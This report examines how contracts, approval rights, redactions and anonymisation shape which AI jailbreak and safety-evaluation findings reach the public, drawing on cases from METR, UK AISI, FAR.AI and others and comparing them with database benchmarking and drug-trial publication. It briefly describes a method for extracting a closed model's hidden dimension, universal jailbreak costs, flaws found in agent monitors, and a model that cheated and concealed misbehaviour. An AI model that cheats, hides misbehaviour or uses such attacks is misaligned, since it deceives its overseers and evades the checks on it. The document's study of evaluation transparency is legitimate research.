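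METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is a benchmark index, which gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, but Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress down. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a trade-off for getting the report. The bottleneck analysis may be the most useful part for forecasting whether the acceleration will continue.

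A few weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Readers of the November assessment have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the case.

The redactions still left in a comparison that was embarrassing for Anthropic. In its public risk report in August, the company had said that the speedup of its research was "not yet" a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate just below 2 in the private version. Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic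 could have redacted the private figures and left its public wording unchallenged, but it let METR publish the comparison.

### What blocked reports would look like

Several of METR's published reviews contain serious criticism of the developer, but their conclusions about the overall level of risk are much more favorable to the developer.

| Subject of the review | Criticism or unfavourable finding | Verdict |
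|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Some claims about hidden reasoning and monitoring may be overconfident | Sabotage risk is low |
| Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Several supporting claims are weak without more analysis | Risk is very low but not negligible |
| Automated research in Anthropic's February report (May 2026) | The argument does not adequately support the conclusion | The conclusion is still right: risk is very low |
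| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | The model cheated often and concealed misbehaviour | It could not fully automate AI research |
| Automated research in Anthropic's August report (November 2026) | Models may already have crossed an early warning threshold | Catastrophic risk was low |

The last row comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which METR disagreed with Anthropic about the company's own threshold. That disagreement and the passages on cheating are good evidence that developers don't block everything unfavourable.

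None of these reviews tested what a developer would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use. METR may never have reached that conclusion, and its reasons for thinking the risk low are often persuasive. But a developer that blocked only reports with that conclusion would leave the same public record as one that blocked nothing. If a developer commissioned ten reports and suppressed the two with alarming conclusions, the other eight could still carry a true statement that review had changed none of their conclusions.

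METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations the organisation has done since March 2023, 12 of them in partnership with developers. The three done without company involvement were all of Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. Every evaluation on the list led to a publication, so the list doesn't show how many METR started and had to abandon.

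METR (2026) restricts information about non-public models, including which developer it is working with, to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the work by codename. The policy protects developers' secrets, and METR probably couldn't get such deep access without it. But if a developer blocked a report, only a few people at METR would know, and their contract would probably forbid them to say so.

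Other testers' reports have the same limitation, including those by Irregular and Apollo that OpenAI approved. SecureBio was able to publish the weakness it found in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, but by then OpenAI had supplied a variant that didn't have that weakness.

METR does not accept payment for its assessments, which removes one source of pressure. It does accept free use of the models, which it estimates was worth roughly $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation. Its dependence on access is probably a more important source of pressure, since a developer that disliked one report could decline to take part in the next without breaking any contract.

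The closest thing to an attack result in this record is a test of Anthropic's internal defences. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to a summary METR published in March 2026. METR did not publish some of the findings until two months later, in the Frontier Risk Report. It did not say whether Anthropic had asked for the delay, whether the company needed time to fix the flaws, or whether METR had saved the material for the longer report.

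## When are the model, the developer or the tester left unnamed?

A tester can publish every number from a test without saying whose model it was. A published result may not name the model (or its exact version), the developer, the tester or whoever paid for the work. Readers often can't tell whether a contract required the omission, the developer asked for it or the authors chose it. The table gives an example of each omission.

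| What is missing | Case | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| The model | UK AISI published jailbreak results for five models under colour names in 2024 | Not established |
| The developer | A 2023 hacking contest hid which of nine companies had made each chatbot | Probably the companies, through agreements with the organisers |
| The tester | Zhipu AI would not name the organisations it planned to use in 2025 | Zhipu AI, by its own account |
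| The funder | Epoch AI did not say at first that OpenAI had paid for its mathematics benchmark | OpenAI, under the contract |

### Models under colour names

In its first published tests, UK AISI referred to five models from major developers as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. UK AISI (2024) reported that all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks and that some gave harmful answers even when nobody had tried to get round their safeguards. According to AISI's *Our fourth progress report*, the models were already publicly available, so the institute wasn't protecting an unreleased product. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers couldn't tell whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

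The colour names may have been a condition of access or UK AISI's own choice. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports a complaint by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, that UK AISI could get access to models only if the companies agreed. UK AISI may therefore have left the names out to keep the companies' cooperation.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 systems but doesn't name the models in its jailbreak results. The institute said it wanted to show trends and "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". So it chose to leave the models unnamed, although its agreements with developers could have required the same thing.

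By 2026 AISI was naming models in reports on a single system, such as its evaluation of GPT-5.5's hacking ability. These reports don't show that it would name a model whose safeguards had failed badly, because a high hacking score is much less embarrassing than a quick jailbreak and may even help sell the model.

### A named model with one number missing

Researchers can also name the model, the developer and themselves but leave out one finding. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed how to extract information about a closed model's design through its public API.

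In its last step, a language model turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The length of the internal list, called the hidden dimension, roughly indicates the model's size. Because the internal list is much shorter than the list of scores, the scores can vary in only as many independent ways as the internal list has numbers. The researchers collected scores for many random prompts and counted the independent patterns to work out the hidden dimension. This cost about $1 for OpenAI's small ada model and $200 to $800 for two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo.

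*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* gives the dimensions of ada (1,024) and two other models that OpenAI was phasing out. For gpt-3.5-turbo, it reports only that the attack worked and that OpenAI confirmed the dimension the authors found. A note in the paper states that OpenAI asked them not to publish that dimension, while the main text describes a decision reached in discussions with the company. The authors' blog post of the same name (2024) refers to a responsible disclosure agreement. OpenAI evidently made the request and the authors accepted it, but it is unclear whether they had already promised to accept such requests.

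This omission did little harm to readers, because they know what is missing and who wanted it left out. It also gave OpenAI only limited protection. Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind, so employees of a competitor learned the number even though the team deleted its data.

Permission also affected which developers appeared in the results. Google's PaLM-2 was vulnerable to the attack too, but Carlini and colleagues attacked only the production models for which they could get advance permission. All of those were OpenAI's, so the company that cooperated was the only one with published figures.

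### Testers without names

In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, Zhipu AI declined to name its testers but said their access was generous, with the safety filters off, more than three weeks of testing and no limit on queries. Because the testers were unnamed, nobody could ask them whether this was true. In the same survey, OpenAI named the US and British government institutes and three private testing organisations.

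Testers themselves sometimes want anonymity, as some of Anthropic's Glasswing partners reportedly did. But readers need to know who the testers are to judge their skill and independence. If outside experts fail to find a jailbreak, the result is much more reassuring when they have jailbroken other models. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, asks testers to disclose their relationship with the developer so that readers can look for bias.

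### A funder revealed late

In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of new, unpublished mathematics problems that models couldn't have seen in training. According to Fortune (2025), earlier models scored under 2%, and OpenAI's o3 scored just over 25% in a December demonstration by the company. On the day OpenAI announced o3, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. A contractor then complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that mathematicians who had written problems for the benchmark hadn't known about the funding.

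Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before revealing the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before o3 appeared. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the solutions to all but a separate set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising.

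Epoch AI disclosed less than the contract allowed. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, first wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access to the problems. Epoch AI later clarified that it could have told contributors that an AI company was paying, and admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

The contract for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, left Epoch AI free to test any model and publish the results, so a clause that protects publication doesn't guarantee that readers know who owns the test. OpenAI had promised not to train on the FrontierMath problems, but only verbally. Ownership of a jailbreak benchmark could also be hidden, and a developer that secretly owned the prompts could train its filters to catch them and score well without being any safer against other prompts.

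### Licences that forbid publishing test results

Database companies have restricted the publication of test results for decades. In 1982 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues compared several databases and found that Oracle's was very slow. Dyck (2002), in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, reports DeWitt's recollection that Oracle's Larry Ellison rang the head of department and demanded that the university fire him. The university refused. Oracle and other vendors then added licence terms that banned customers from publishing performance figures. These terms became known as DeWitt clauses.

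Database benchmarks often compare anonymous systems, and a primary reason is licence terms that restrict publishing the results, according to Databricks (2021), a data company that dropped its own such clause. Researchers can publish the speeds without breaking the licence if readers can't identify the products. Many cloud vendors still restrict comparisons, according to *Transparency in benchmarking*, Dicken's post about removing the clause from the terms of PlanetScale, a database company.

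Some vendors have tried softer terms. *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020) quotes an Amazon Web Services term under which Amazon may test the other party's products and publish the results, whatever that party's own terms say. A licence from TPC, an industry body that sets database benchmarks, lets academics publish results if they don't use them for marketing. Other users may publish if they state that their figures aren't comparable with official results.

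OpenAI's ordinary terms don't contain a DeWitt clause, which restricts only the publication of performance figures, but their ban on circumventing safeguards can similarly discourage researchers from publishing attack results. OpenAI's right to approve what pre-deployment testers publish goes further than a DeWitt clause because it covers more than performance figures.

Evidence about other AI products is patchier. The benchmark group MLCommons lets the provider of an open-weight model decline publication only if the model's licence or terms prohibit benchmarking. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the providers of the eight models in the group's latest jailbreak test declined. This doesn't show what the terms of closed services allow. In the forum post *DeWitt Clause*, a customer reads Google Cloud's terms as requiring written consent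 to publish tests of its Spanner database, but one customer's reading of database terms is weak evidence about the terms for Google's AI models.

### What readers lose

UK AISI's trends report compares two AI systems without naming them, so readers can't tell which one was harder to break. The systems were released six months apart. AISI's experts broke one in ten minutes with a publicly known jailbreak, but needed more than seven hours and a new method to break the other. Both jailbreaks were universal and got answers to requests about biological misuse.

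Because AISI didn't name the systems, readers can't tell whether one developer improved its safeguards or two developers had very different ones. Other researchers can't repeat the attacks on the same versions or check whether the developers fixed the weaknesses. A company that uses one of the systems doesn't know whether it's using the one that took ten minutes to break.

Customers can't work out how well a model resists attack from its general ability either. UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship, with differences in scores accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

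Leaving the models unnamed mattered less in May 2024, when all five failed, because a reader could reasonably have concluded that no leading chatbot was safe from simple jailbreaks. Some safeguards now take far more effort to break than others, so without the names, customers lack information that could change their choice.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) shows what readers can learn when testers name the models. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks on four products and estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as hacking.

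| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for hacking; $58 for an attack that worked in every field tested |

The figures depend on FAR.AI's tools, and a skilled attacker might do better. They are still far more useful to a customer than the results for the two models that UK AISI left unnamed. They also add to the public record on Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Google DeepMind gave only its own summary of what outside testers had found before release.

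Naming a weak model tells attackers where to start, and FAR.AI expects an attacker refused by one model to try several others. But when a jailbreak costs $58 and its parts are on public forums, attackers can find the weak model themselves, while most customers won't try, and those who do may break the terms of service. Withholding the name makes more sense when experts needed many hours to find the weakness and the developer hasn't fixed it.

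### What anonymity makes possible

Developers may agree to a test only if the results can't be used to rank them. At the DEF CON security conference in 2023, about 2,200 people attacked models from nine companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reports that the organisers made the models anonymous and would probably be unable to compare the companies in their final report. Sven Cattell, who helped organise the event, said that its agreements were "more constraining than I'd like". Even with these agreements, the companies took part only after the White House got involved.

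In return for anonymity, the public got data that the contest's report, quoted by OODA Loop, describes as the largest semi-public collection of long conversations with several models. The data might never have existed if names had been attached. This argument for anonymity is weaker for models that anyone can test, because researchers don't need the developer to take part, although they may need its permission to attack the model.

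Anonymity can also prevent misleading rankings. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early version of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. While a test is still in development, MLCommons' policy is to run it only on open-weight models and report the results anonymously. The public results, in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, list 39 systems as "De-Identified System 1" and so on. Of these, 35 received a lower grade under attack than on ordinary harmful requests.

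MLCommons had good reason to be careful, because by its own account its automatic judge marked 17.1% of unsafe answers as safe and 29.7% of safe answers as unsafe. Two systems with similar scores could easily have been ranked in the wrong order, and the company with the lower score would have had a fair complaint.

When models' scores differ only slightly, testers can often report the uncertainty instead of hiding the models' names. The Canadian guidance gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 out of 100, but whose likely ranges overlap, so readers shouldn't conclude that the second is better. Publishing the ranges would prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't correct for a judge that is consistently harsher on one model's style of answer.

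### Naming later, or naming less

MLCommons named the models once its method had improved. In October 2026 it published an overall grade for each of eight open-weight models, along with the difference between its results with and without jailbreaks. On average, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger models apparently gave fewer unsafe answers when jailbreaks were used, which would have made them look excellent in a ranking alone. They may have been robust, or they may have misunderstood the altered requests or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak.

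Maple and colleagues withheld each model's results for particular kinds of harm because they couldn't yet give proper margins of error. They plan to publish most of these later, but expect to keep results on weapons of mass destruction pooled across models. Child-safety experts advised them that each model's results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that deal with such abuse. MLCommons also reserves the full evidence for authorised auditors, so someone outside the project can check a result without the public seeing the attack prompts.

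The Canadian guidance proposes a similar division. Developers and trusted institutions could receive the jailbreak methods, while the public would get the model's identity, version and settings but no details that help attackers. UK AISI belongs to the same international network as the Canadian institute. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls the guidance "a case for maximum transparency", although AISI's own trends report had withheld the names a few months earlier.

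Temporary anonymity can also improve a test. In a 2025 contest that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times. The organisers kept the models anonymous during the contest (Gray Swan, 2025), which presumably stopped participants from choosing targets by reputation. Organisers can reveal the names afterwards without losing that benefit.

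For an attack result, the tester and developer could agree to name the model after a fix or on a fixed date. A developer that controls the date can choose the one that suits it best. Epoch AI had to wait for OpenAI's permission, which came only when the company was about to announce a strong score on the benchmark it had paid for. Carlini and colleagues published the hidden dimensions of the models that OpenAI was phasing out, because disclosure no longer seemed harmful. By the same reasoning, they could publish the figure for the gpt-3.5-turbo models once OpenAI retires them, but they set no date for doing so.

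## How do these clauses affect which attack results reach the literature?

Approval rights, redactions and missing names affect results that researchers have already found and written up. Many attack results are lost before that stage. A researcher may never apply for access, may avoid the test most likely to annoy the developer, or may leave the worst finding out of the draft. The developer then has nothing to refuse, so its approval record looks clean even though results have been lost.

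| Stage | How an attack result disappears | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Applying for access | Researchers who want to publish freely don't sign, or the developer turns them away | Nothing, unless someone complains |
| Choosing a test | The tester avoids attacks that could cost them their account | Which models and attacks appear in papers |
| Writing | The tester softens or omits a finding to stay on good terms | Almost nothing |
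| Approval | The developer refuses the text or cuts the finding | A redaction statement, if the contract allows one |
| Timing | The result appears after the developer has replaced the model | The dates |

These losses mislead readers when severe findings are lost more often than mild ones. If every kind of finding were lost at the same rate, the literature would be smaller but would still contain each kind in the right proportion.

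### An invented example with 40 findings

Suppose outside testers find 40 flaws in one model's safeguards. Ten are severe, such as universal jailbreaks, and 30 are mild, such as a trick that produces one rude answer. The developer clears 27 of the mild findings for publication but only three of the severe ones. Readers see 30 findings and conclude that 10% of the known flaws are severe, when the true figure is 25%.

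In general, if p is the true share of severe findings, s is the fraction of severe findings that appear and m is the fraction of mild findings that appear, then

share that readers see = ps / (ps + (1 − p)m)

The true odds of severe to mild findings are 10 to 30, or 1 to 3. Multiplying by the ratio of their clearance rates, s/m, which is 0.3/0.9 or one third, gives odds of 1 to 9, so one cleared finding in ten is severe. The distortion depends only on that ratio.

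| Mild findings that appear | Severe findings that appear | Total readers see | Severe among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 36 | 9 | 25% |
| 90% | 60% | 33 | 6 | 18% |
| 90% | 30% | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 28 | 1 | 4% |
| 60% | 20% | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| 30% | 90% | 18 | 9 | 50% |

A developer that clears 60% and 20% is much stricter than one that clears 90% and 30%, but it leaves readers with the same wrong impression. The bottom row shows the opposite bias, which is a risk in research that needs no approval. A researcher who tries 20 attacks and gets one to work will usually write about that one, because journals and journalists want striking results. Independent academic papers may therefore make models look weaker than they are, while reports written under contract may make them look stronger.

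Small differences between the survival rates of mild and severe findings also compound from stage to stage. Leaving aside who applies, if 95% of mild findings and 80% of severe ones survive each of the other four stages, about 24 of the 30 mild findings and four of the ten severe ones get through. Severe findings then make up 14% of what readers see, compared with 25% of the original findings.

Review clauses can keep severe findings out of the literature even when the developer refuses very little, because testers may not submit findings they expect it to block. Suppose testers hold back most of their severe findings for this reason and submit only four, along with all 30 mild ones. The developer refuses three mild findings and approves the rest. It can truthfully report that it cleared 31 of 34 submissions, including every severe finding it received. Readers still see only four severe findings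 out of 31, or 13%.

A public count of all findings by severity would correct much of this distortion. If the count showed 40 findings, 10 of them severe, readers would know the true share of severe findings even though they could read about only 3 of them. They could also work out the clearance rates for severe and other findings. A total without severity would help less. Readers would know that 10 findings were missing but not how many of those were severe, so the number of severe findings could be anywhere from 3 to 13, or 7.5% to 32.5% of the total.

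The count would need a shared definition of "severe". *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes standardised reports of AI flaws, which would make developers' counts easier to compare. Anthropic's draft scale would work badly for this because a hacking jailbreak can receive a lower rating while the method stays secret. The count would also miss any flaws that testers never looked for.

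### Who gets in

*Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* found that limited access to relevant models frequently constrains researchers' work. Publication terms probably add to the problem by deterring some applicants more than others. A doctoral student who needs a paper within a year has little reason to sign a contract that lets the developer block its publication, while a security consultancy that gets paid either way may not mind. If so, the people with the strongest reason to publish are the least likely to get access to an unreleased model.

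Personal connections may also affect who gets access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al.) describes a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to join the company's programmes. Applicants without connections sometimes got no reply.

Some outsiders take part in a test without controlling the model. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. They asked whether evaluators could choose their targets, publish without restriction, continue from one model to the next and attack a system without risking their access to it. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for computers, funding or model access had at most partial independence.

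In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated data in Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and no document shows Kenya running the models. The study is small and relies on published documents, so it may have missed some of what the institutes did. This division of work matters for attack results because outsiders have found jailbreaks that translate a forbidden request into a language with little training data. Someone who speaks the language can't follow up on a suspicious answer without being able to query the model.

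Contracts can also restrict a tester who does have access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that overly restrictive terms could stop evaluators from pursuing unexpected findings. For example, a tester whose agreement covers ten biology questions may suspect that an attack that works on them would also work on hacking questions, but have no permission to try it.

### What researchers choose to attack

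In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their usage policies. The review found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. Outsiders therefore can't check how the companies justified the suspensions.

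*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* also describes how this risk changed people's work:

- Some delayed or narrowed their research, or waited to see what happened to the first person who tried something.
- Some chose milder attacks, for example on text rather than on images or on a model's use of tools.
- Some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts.

These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they don't show how common the behaviour was. The authors point out that their sample leaves out anyone the risk deterred completely, which would make the problem look smaller than it is. But they were arguing for legal protection, so they had a reason to collect bad experiences. They also say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. After reading a draft of the paper, the company extended its safe harbour to some academic safety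 research, although the scope remained ambiguous.

According to Stanford HAI, many companies promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but more than a year later they had kept that promise unevenly.

The clearest recent example of terms changing a study is *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026), in which Qualcomm researchers measured how reliably four jailbreak methods work when repeated. They tested only open-weight models, because systematic jailbreak testing of closed ones would probably violate the providers' terms. For the same reason, they did not use GPT-5.2 to judge whether answers were harmful. To check whether a commercial model gives the same answer twice, they sent two Claude models 20 harmless prompts, such as a request for a haiku about the ocean. They acknowledge that they don't know whether their main results apply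 to products like Claude.

Two other papers show which models jailbreak research tends to use. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tests seven open-weight models chosen to cover the recent literature. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) selects its attacks by trying them on six models common in earlier work.

| Paper | Open-weight models attacked | Closed models attacked |
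|---|---|---|
| Monteuuis and colleagues (May) | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Gemma 3, Granite | None |
| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (August) | Llama 2, 3 and 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Vicuna | None |
| *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (September) | Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 |

Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, and none of the closed models was its developer's best product in 2026. Terms of service are only one possible reason researchers use these models. Some attacks need the model's internals, which only open-weight models provide, and a downloaded model stays the same while a closed one may change. Researchers also reuse old models to compare their results with earlier papers, so an early choice influenced by access can last for years. Longpre and colleagues noted in 2024 that most of this research concentrated on OpenAI's models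 and Llama models, the latter because nobody could close the researcher's account.

By contrast, *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found that commercial services made up 77.7% of the language-model citations in its sample of biomedical papers. This is consistent with the idea that terms of service affect which models researchers use, since jailbreaking a chatbot usually breaks its terms and asking it to summarise medical evidence does not. The comparison is loose, however, because biomedical researchers also rarely need access to a model's internals.

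The choice of models affects what readers learn. *CASCADE* found that persona attacks, which tell the model to play a fixed character, did worse on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 than simply asking the harmful question. A method that looks successful in the literature can therefore be useless against newer products. New products can also have weaknesses that the old models lack, and these may go unreported when few people have permission to look for them.

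Three papers are too few to represent the field. FAR.AI and 0DIN have both published attacks on current closed models and named the models. Such work seems to come more from specialist organisations than from academics who depend on an ordinary account, but confirming this would require counting the papers.

### Keeping access by keeping quiet

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that outside assessors may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could endanger their future access. Testers can feel this pressure even if the developer has made no threat and does not intend to retaliate, because they cannot rule retaliation out. Suppose a tester expects continued access to lead to 20 more papers, and values publishing an unfavourable finding as much as one paper. If the tester believes publishing the finding has more than a 5% chance of ending the access, the tester does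 better by leaving it out.

A tester can bias a report without lying or even making a conscious decision to do so. Every draft contains findings that might be mistakes. If the tester double-checks the unflattering ones and drops those that remain doubtful, but keeps doubtful findings that are reassuring, the report will be biased even though every sentence in it is defensible. METR has described setting a higher standard for some unflattering claims about developers, though it did so openly.

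Developers also have a reason to allow criticism, because a tester's approval is useful to them only if the public believes the tester was willing to criticise them. They don't always punish criticism. Anthropic, for example, gave METR deeper access a few months after METR criticised one of the company's risk arguments.

Testers with other sources of work probably find it easier to be candid. A commenter on Buck's *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment* compared AI assessors to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that stayed quiet about Enron because it didn't want to lose such a big client. Buck agreed that the tension was concerning, but said that Redwood Research depends little on official relationships with developers and could survive losing them, though the loss would be disappointing.

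Buck also argues that if a developer withholds its evidence and the assessor makes a best guess, the developer gains whenever its true result is worse than the guess. The assessor could remove this incentive by assuming the worst, but then its ratings would no longer be good estimates, and the developer could tell people with inside knowledge that the assessor had no idea what was going on.

### Results that arrive too late

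A finding can pass every other stage and still reach customers too late to be of much use. Peer review and publication alone may take up much of a commercial model's supported life, according to *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*. Developer review adds more time. Researchers can avoid a journal's delay by posting the paper online first, but that doesn't avoid the developer's delay.

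Suppose a model stays on sale for twelve months. A mild finding needs one month of developer review and appears four months after the launch, which leaves customers eight months to take it into account. A severe finding goes back and forth between the tester and the developer's lawyers and appears after ten months, which leaves them two. Anyone who later counts the papers will find both and see no bias, even though customers had much less time to act on the severe finding.

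Late publication also makes a result harder to check, since nobody can repeat an attack on a model the developer has switched off. The model may also change before then. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) notes that developers update many closed models silently, so researchers can't confirm whether a behaviour persists from one version to another. If a second team fails to reproduce a jailbreak, the first team may have been wrong or the developer may have fixed the flaw.

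### Choosing one test out of many

A developer can also change the public record by running many tests and releasing only the result it likes. The best measurements of this effect concern general performance rather than attacks. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into model scores, which companies like to advertise.

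*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site let a few companies test several variants of a model privately and publish only the score of their preferred one. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. The study found no private variants from academic laboratories.

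Picking the highest of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the variants are equally good, because every score includes some luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily be chance. A company allowed to hide one score could have published only the higher one. Two versions of a larger model that did differ scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

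If the margins of error are 95% intervals, chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 11 points. By a rough calculation, the best of 27 equally good models would then score about 21 points too high on average, and variants that really differed would give the company more to choose from. The paper's simulation implies larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies in the study and believed that the site had shown its own model to users too rarely.

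A developer could distort attack results in the same way, by choosing which report to release. Suppose a typical outside team has a 60% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in two weeks. A developer that hires one team has a 40% chance of getting a clean report. If it hires five teams that work independently, the chance of at least one clean report is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The developer could then publish only a clean report, and that report would be accurate. No public evidence shows a developer doing this, but confidentiality terms as broad as those in OpenAI's biology bounties would hide it.

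Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to a few private variants at a time, for example three. For attack tests, the nearest equivalent would be to publish how many teams tried and how many succeeded.

### What drug trials show

Medicine has a longer record, because drug companies have paid academics to test their products under similar clauses for decades. In the best-known case, the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid medicine, paid for a comparison with three rival versions. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, and her colleagues found that all four were equivalent. Their contract required the company's written consent for publication. In January 1995, under threat of legal action, they withdrew the paper from the journal *JAMA*, which had already accepted it. The journal published it in 1997.

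Other researchers have measured how common such clauses are by reading trial protocols, the detailed plans that ethics committees must approve. In a 2006 study, Gøtzsche and colleagues found constraints on publication in 40 of 44 industry trials that Danish committees approved in 1994 and 1995, and in 41 of 44 from 2004. In half of the trials, the company could have prevented publication.

The largest of these studies is *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (2016). Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues read 647 protocols that six committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003 for trials with industry involvement. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication, and 393 of those (86%) gave the company the right to disapprove a paper or at least to review it. The researchers had meant to count disapproval and review separately but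 combined them because the wording was so ambiguous. Review and approval rights may also be hard to tell apart in AI contracts.

Readers of the resulting papers rarely learned about these rights. Kasenda and colleagues found publications for 268 trials whose agreements they had read, and 197 of the publications didn't mention the agreement. In 18 cases, the paper suggested that the authors had been free to publish, although the protocol contained a restriction.

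The practice has continued in more recent trials. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) obtained documents for 42 Danish trials from 2012 and 2013 for *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*. Of the 32 trials that companies fully sponsored, 29 placed constraints on the investigators. Across all 42, the company could delay publication in 21 trials, and the investigators had to comply with its comments in 13. None of the patient consent forms mentioned the restrictions. The researchers had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, which limited the examples they could give.

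These studies show how common these rights were, but not how often companies used them. In the data from Kasenda and colleagues, 61% of the trials in which the company could review or disapprove papers led to a publication, compared with 72% of those without constraints. This may be a sign that companies used their rights, but only 39 trials had no constraints, so the gap could be chance. Academics rather than companies sponsored most of those 39, so the two groups probably differed in other ways too.

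There is better evidence linking a sponsor's money to favourable results. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of medical evidence, that drew on 48 earlier studies. The review found that industry-sponsored studies were more likely than others to report that a treatment worked and to recommend it, and less likely to find harms. A 2017 update used 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials and reached much the same results, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that, among heavily cited recent trials, those funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product 92% of the time, and those with mixed funding 80% of the time.

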